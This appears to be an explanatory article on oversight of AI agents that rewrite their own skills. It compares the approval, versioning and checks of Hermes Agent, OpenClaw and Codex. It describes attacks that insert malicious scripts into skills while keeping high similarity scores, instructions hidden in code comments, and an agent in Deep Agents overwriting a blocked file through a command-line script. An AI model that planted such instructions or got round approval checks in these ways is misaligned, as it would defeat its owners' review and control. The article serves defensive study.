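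A high similarity score doesn't show that a change is safe. In a second experiment, attack programs had inserted malicious instructions or scripts into 360 skills, and 335 still counted as near copies of a harmless skill. Liu and colleagues could pair 262 with their clean originals. The attack had changed the instructions in 252 of those pairs, and all 252 still scored above 0.85. One of the two attack programs added a line telling the agent to run a malicious script, which a reviewer who skipped everything above 0.85 would have missed.

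Harmless changes can score lower on similarity than harmful ones. Instructions that the model only reworded, restyled or obscured scored between 0.74 and 0.88, while those the attacks changed averaged about 0.97. Rewording touches nearly every sentence, but an attack may need to change only one. An agent's own mistakes can be just as small, such as dropping the call that removes duplicates. No similarity threshold can therefore separate harmless edits from harmful ones.

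Comments don't affect how Python runs a program, but an agent may read them when it uses or edits a skill. In `stack`, the expected coordinates appeared only in a comment. By default, the fingerprint method removes comments from Python code before comparing it. Ignoring comments can avoid voiding 13 approvals over a spelling mistake, but Liu and colleagues point out that an instruction hidden in a comment also leaves the code's fingerprint unchanged.

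Liu and colleagues conclude that "a fuzzy match routes and never certifies". The fingerprint can find the approved version that a new skill most resembles. Exact hashes then show which parts differ, and the check starts with those parts and covers how they work with the unchanged ones. This approach seems right, although Liu and colleagues haven't measured how much work it saves. It doesn't solve the problem of dependents, because an untouched `stack` has a similarity of exactly 1 to its approved version even if a skill it depends on has changed.

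### Who approves a rewrite in agents in use

Two widely documented agents apply their own edits immediately by default and let the user undo them later. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems in October 2026, using the makers' documentation and code. Nearly all had working ways to store skills, load them and control what they may do. Of the 15 gaps the paper found, 14 concerned recording how the agent used a skill, checking whether it worked, and controlling revisions.

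The table compares three of these systems.

| | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a rewrite | Nobody by default, or the user if an approval setting is on | Nobody by default, or the user for background edits in "propose" mode | The person who asks for it, or a reviewer if the team releases skills as a plugin |
| Old versions | A log of every change, up to a size limit | The newest ten for each skill | The project's version control, if the skills are stored there |
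| Checks on an edit | Format checks and warnings | Format checks and a security scan | An optional set of test prompts for the skill |
| New review of dependents | None described | None described | None described |

In Hermes Agent, a background review runs about every ten turns and may edit any skill it learns from, including skills the user wrote by hand. Nous Research's *Curator* explains that users can "pin" a skill to protect it from deletion, but the agent can still rewrite a pinned skill.

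The log stores each changed file with hashes from before and after the edit, much as Metere proposes, and a user can undo a single edit. But if Hermes can't write to the log, the edit still goes through. The undo also restores only the files changed in that edit, so it could bring back the old `grasp` and leave the adapted `stack` in place.

With the approval setting on, Hermes holds each edit until the user accepts it, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*. The user can look at the differences first but doesn't have to. Xia and colleagues tested this preview and found that when the agent replaced a whole skill file, it failed with the same error for valid and broken versions. If the user approved anyway, Hermes applied the valid version, which the user had not been able to preview, and rejected the broken one. The log didn't link the new version to the approval, so an auditor couldn't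 use it to tell what the user had agreed to.

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that keeps the skills it writes for itself in a part of the program called Skill Workshop. It edits a skill as soon as the skill misleads it, and also reviews conversations in the background. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* describes a "propose" mode in which background reviews only save drafts, and the user decides whether to apply them.

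An edit can take effect in the middle of a task. If the agent rereads the skill during the same turn, it may get the new text, while a helper agent that received a copy earlier keeps the old one. The two agents can then be using different versions on the same task, which Metere's rule would prevent.

OpenClaw checks its edits most carefully when it shortens a long skill, which it does for at most one skill a day. A second model call compares the old and new texts rule by rule. If it finds a missing or weaker rule, the rewriter gets one chance to fix it. If that fails, the old version stays. Ordinary edits don't get this check. It guards against the kind of loss that Guo and colleagues measured when models rewrote skills without feedback, but the same model writes and reviews the new text, so it may miss its own mistakes.

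OpenClaw was stricter at first. Its launch post described new skills as proposals that the agent could not run while they were pending. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* had background learning off by default and, in its sample settings, required a person's approval before the agent applied a proposal. A later version let the agent apply proposals without an extra prompt by default. According to ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an outside guide, version 2026.10.10 then removed the setup that some users relied on to review every change. The current "propose" mode restores part of that protection.

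Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a built-in skill creator that the user starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex detects changes to skill files automatically, so an edit normally takes effect when the file is saved. Xia and colleagues found that Codex offers better testing than Hermes or OpenClaw if a team sets it up. The team can run a set of prompts written for one skill, check the recorded steps with scripts, and review the skill before releasing it to others. Codex can also log which skill the agent used, but the log entries that Xia and colleagues examined don't identify the version, so an auditor could tell that the agent used the `stack` skill last month but not which version of it.

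Warp, which makes a command-line program for software developers, uses feedback from its users to improve its agents, according to Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (August 2026). Such feedback can reveal faults that no test covers. But a user who complains about a misplaced block would blame stacking, and someone would still have to trace the fault to the edit in `grasp`.

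An approval rule also has to cover every way of changing a file. Xia and colleagues tested this in Deep Agents, an open-source system from LangChain. Their rule against editing one file blocked the agent's file-editing tool, but a script the agent ran from the command line still overwrote the file. Requiring approval for each command prevented this bypass. An agent with command-line access might be able to edit its own skill files without approval in the same way.

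Some approvals also cover more than the reviewer read. The documentation for GitHub's Copilot command-line agent describes a skill that converts images with a script and can approve command-line use in advance. If somebody later edits the script, that approval presumably still applies, because it covers command-line use in general rather than one version of the script.

### What people check when they compare versions

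Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person looks at the right evidence. The *SkillLens* study gave 20 people with relevant experience eight versions of a web-search skill, with results on 100 questions. Each person had 40 minutes to choose a change worth investigating, revise the skill, run it again, and decide whether to keep the revision. Ten used SkillLens, which links each change in results to the skill's text and the agent's recorded steps. The other ten had tables, raw records and a chat assistant.

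The two groups differed mainly in their reasons for keeping a revision. People with the ordinary tools kept revisions that had fixed one question or a few, even when a larger set of errors remained. Some also took one good rerun as proof that their explanation was right. People with SkillLens checked whether results on other questions had improved or worsened before deciding. The first group's approach has much the same flaw as an admission gate that tests an edit only on the task that prompted it.

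In both groups, nine of the ten people finished the task. Those with SkillLens took a median of 26 minutes, compared with 32 for the others. The researchers don't claim that the final skills were better. Seven people with SkillLens and six without it got top marks for the quality of their evidence, but seven SkillLens users felt confident that the evidence supported their explanation, compared with none of the others. This could mean that SkillLens users judged their evidence more accurately, or that a clear display made them surer than the evidence justified. With ten people in each group, the study can't settle which.

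### Whether a person should approve every edit

The best argument for requiring a human reviewer is that a second model would tend to overlook the same unusual details as the first. A person may know that a warehouse measures everything in room coordinates, or that a strange-looking step is there because of an accident last year. The requirement also stops an agent from extending its own permissions and leaves somebody responsible for the decision.

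The burden of approving edits depends on how often the agent makes them. If an agent works through 200 turns a day and its background review proposes an edit every tenth turn, its owner has 20 edits a day to read, not counting any dependents. OpenClaw keeps at most 50 drafts waiting, and its background reviews save nothing new once the list is full. At that rate, an owner who went away for three days would come back to an agent that had stopped learning in the background. Xia and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, with weak checks letting skills drift and strict ones delaying useful updates. The delay matters because RoboBridge did much worse when it could never revise its skills.

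Owners can also easily approve edits without reading them. Hermes lets them approve all waiting edits with one command. In OpenClaw, they can ask the agent to read the drafts and recommend which to keep, so the agent advises them on its own proposals. These features save time, but an approval given this way adds little independent judgement. How often owners do this is unknown.

The students in Yi and colleagues' study judged edits far more accurately with test results than with the changed lines alone. Hermes's approval setting gives the user only a one-line summary and the changed lines. Adding test results and a list of the skills that rely on the edited one would probably improve review more than asking for approval more often.

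It therefore makes sense to reserve human review for edits where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those that give a skill new permissions, change a helper with many callers, or change a skill that sends messages, spends money or deletes data. Tests and an undo function can handle most of the rest, but undo works only after somebody has noticed a problem. After a silent change, the user may see a fault in `stack`, find no recent edits in its history, and have no reason to look at the history of `grasp`.
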